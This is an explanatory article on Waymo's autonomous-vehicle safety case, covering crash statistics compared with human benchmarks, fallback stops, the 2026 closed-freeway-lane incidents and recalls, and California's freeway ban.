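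Before each release, Waymo reviews whether the software is ready. One of its benchmarks for avoiding collisions is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the developing conflict, a stricter standard than the average driver. After approval, the company monitors whether the cars perform as well as it assumed in the review, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

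The method and crash data are public, but the completed safety case and the pass marks and test results behind a particular release are not. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the hazard analysis included closed freeway lanes, or what integrity level Waymo assigned to the software that should recognise them.

Outsiders have reviewed several parts of the record. The Journal of Safety Research published an article by Favarò and colleagues on the safety case approach, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites, and other journals have published the methods behind the crash comparison. An independent auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry best practices. Reviewing a method or auditing one programme is useful, but it is different from checking whether the evidence for a given release supports the conclusion.

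#### When the car cannot continue

A Waymo car that cannot interpret its surroundings can ask a remote assistant for information while its own software stays in control. If it still cannot continue, the usual fallback is to stop, preferably out of traffic. The UN regulation requires a similar fallback, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes as bringing the vehicle to a safe and controlled state. British delegates were still listing open questions about this requirement in September 2026, including how to assess the risk of a stop and what the system must do afterwards.

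Stopping can itself cause harm, as the Cruise pullover did. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites reports of Waymo cars that held up traffic during a power cut in San Francisco and of one that blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A power cut is also a possible common cause, because it can make many cars request help from the same team of assistants at once. If a stopped Waymo delays an ambulance and a patient dies, the company's crash statistics will not include the death, because no crash occurred.

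### The record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
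|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage estimates from the same counties. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's injury-crash rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

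The age of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers, although the cars are newer than most and have better safety equipment. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo cannot use the mileage data to adjust for the time of day. The totals also combine many versions of the software, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the latest version is better or worse than earlier ones.

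The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result for all crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

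The close agreement on injuries is good evidence that Waymo's choice of method did not create the result. But the check is only partly independent, because IIHS used the same federal crash reports and relied on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

#### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on US roads, which would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If three fatal crashes were expected, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have one or none about 20% of the time, so a low count would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

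Waymo's vehicles were in about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, against an expected 58, which makes a lower death rate plausible. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they do not measure the death rate of Waymo's service.

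### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets only. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025, already aware of the hazard. Baron reported that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, pointed out at the time that higher speeds make freeway collisions more severe and that roadworks and police activity can be different there.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Where the cars could drive |
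|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Seven cars pass between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls almost 3,900 cars | Freeway rides remain paused |
| July | Waymo updates the software | Freeway rides resume, with Phoenix on 29 July |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes | Waymo narrows the permitted conditions on 6 November |
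| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closure | Waymo adds restrictions on 10 and 11 November |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways | Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls covering 4,488 cars | Freeway rides remain paused |

The May and July details come from Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The details of the autumn incidents come from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the recall filings, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 autumn incidents.

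California's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

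Waymo's June recall filing, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, gave two possible explanations: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These need different measures, because more training images of cones could improve recognition but would not help a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid a truck. Neither explanation involves a fault, so both belong in an ISO 21448 analysis.

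One of the November recalls covers closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy when Waymo filed it. The other covers intersections where a person directs traffic. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped correctly at a police officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. The software had not retained the instruction to stop, much as Uber's software had discarded the tracking history of the woman in Tempe. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed this second recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

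A software update meant to correct a safety problem needs its own evidence that it works. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had corrected the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked.

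### Narrowing the domain as a safety measure

Keeping the cars off freeways narrows their operational design domain. In a bow-tie diagram, this reduces how often the threat occurs without changing the barriers. A car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever the integrity of its cone detection. A narrower domain is therefore useful when a barrier has failed and nobody yet knows how to repair it.

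The car must be able to tell where a restriction applies. Software can reliably exclude freeways because they are on the map and do not move. Lane closures can appear overnight, so a rule that keeps cars away from them works only if Waymo learns of each closure in time or the car recognises it, and the cars had already failed to recognise closures. This may be why the partial restriction of 6 November did not prevent the three incidents on 9 November.

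After an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April, the company tightened its weather and map restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In May it still had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. As with the closed lanes, Waymo first used a restriction that depended on changing conditions, then moved to a simpler one.

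Narrowing the operating domain also moves risk elsewhere. Trips that used the freeway now take city streets, which have more intersections, cyclists and pedestrians. At Waymo's average rate, a million extra miles on those streets would result in about 0.67 injury crashes. If passengers switch to human drivers instead, the benchmark rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Calculating the net effect requires a crash rate for Waymo on freeways, where the company has not driven enough miles to establish one.

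### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose the construction closures had led to five crashes with serious injuries, and Waymo had included them in its comparison. Its total would have risen from 3 to 8, still 86% below the benchmark of 58. The headline result would hardly have changed, although five people, perhaps all road workers, would have suffered serious injuries from a hazard the company had known about since before the service began.

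An average can look good because a system controls the common hazards very well. Almost half of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where it had 15 such crashes instead of an expected 404. That result doesn't show how the system behaves around traffic cones, and it doesn't help the people working behind them, who bear the risk of a vehicle entering their work area whether or not they ever use a robotaxi. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) raises a related problem with earlier UN and EU rules, which define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but leave it unclear how a developer should deal with anything beyond overall accident statistics.

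The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is not very reassuring either. Even if the incidents were independent, they would be compatible with a chance of up to 24% that the next one ends in a collision. Several cars entered the same closures, so the incidents were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker still. Entering a closed lane is a top event, and an operator who uses safety indicators would act on a series of top events without waiting for a crash.

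If the average is roughly right, taking Waymo's cars off all roads would lead to more injuries, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. California's order avoids this by applying only to freeways. New state rules from April 2026 made such targeted restrictions possible. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on city streets, where its safety record is strong.

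To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The relevant measure is the number of closures the cars encountered and the share they handled correctly, not crashes per million miles. To claim with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any. It can collect some of this evidence now, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Each time a specialist takes over before a closure, engineers will have to determine whether the car would have stayed out on its own.
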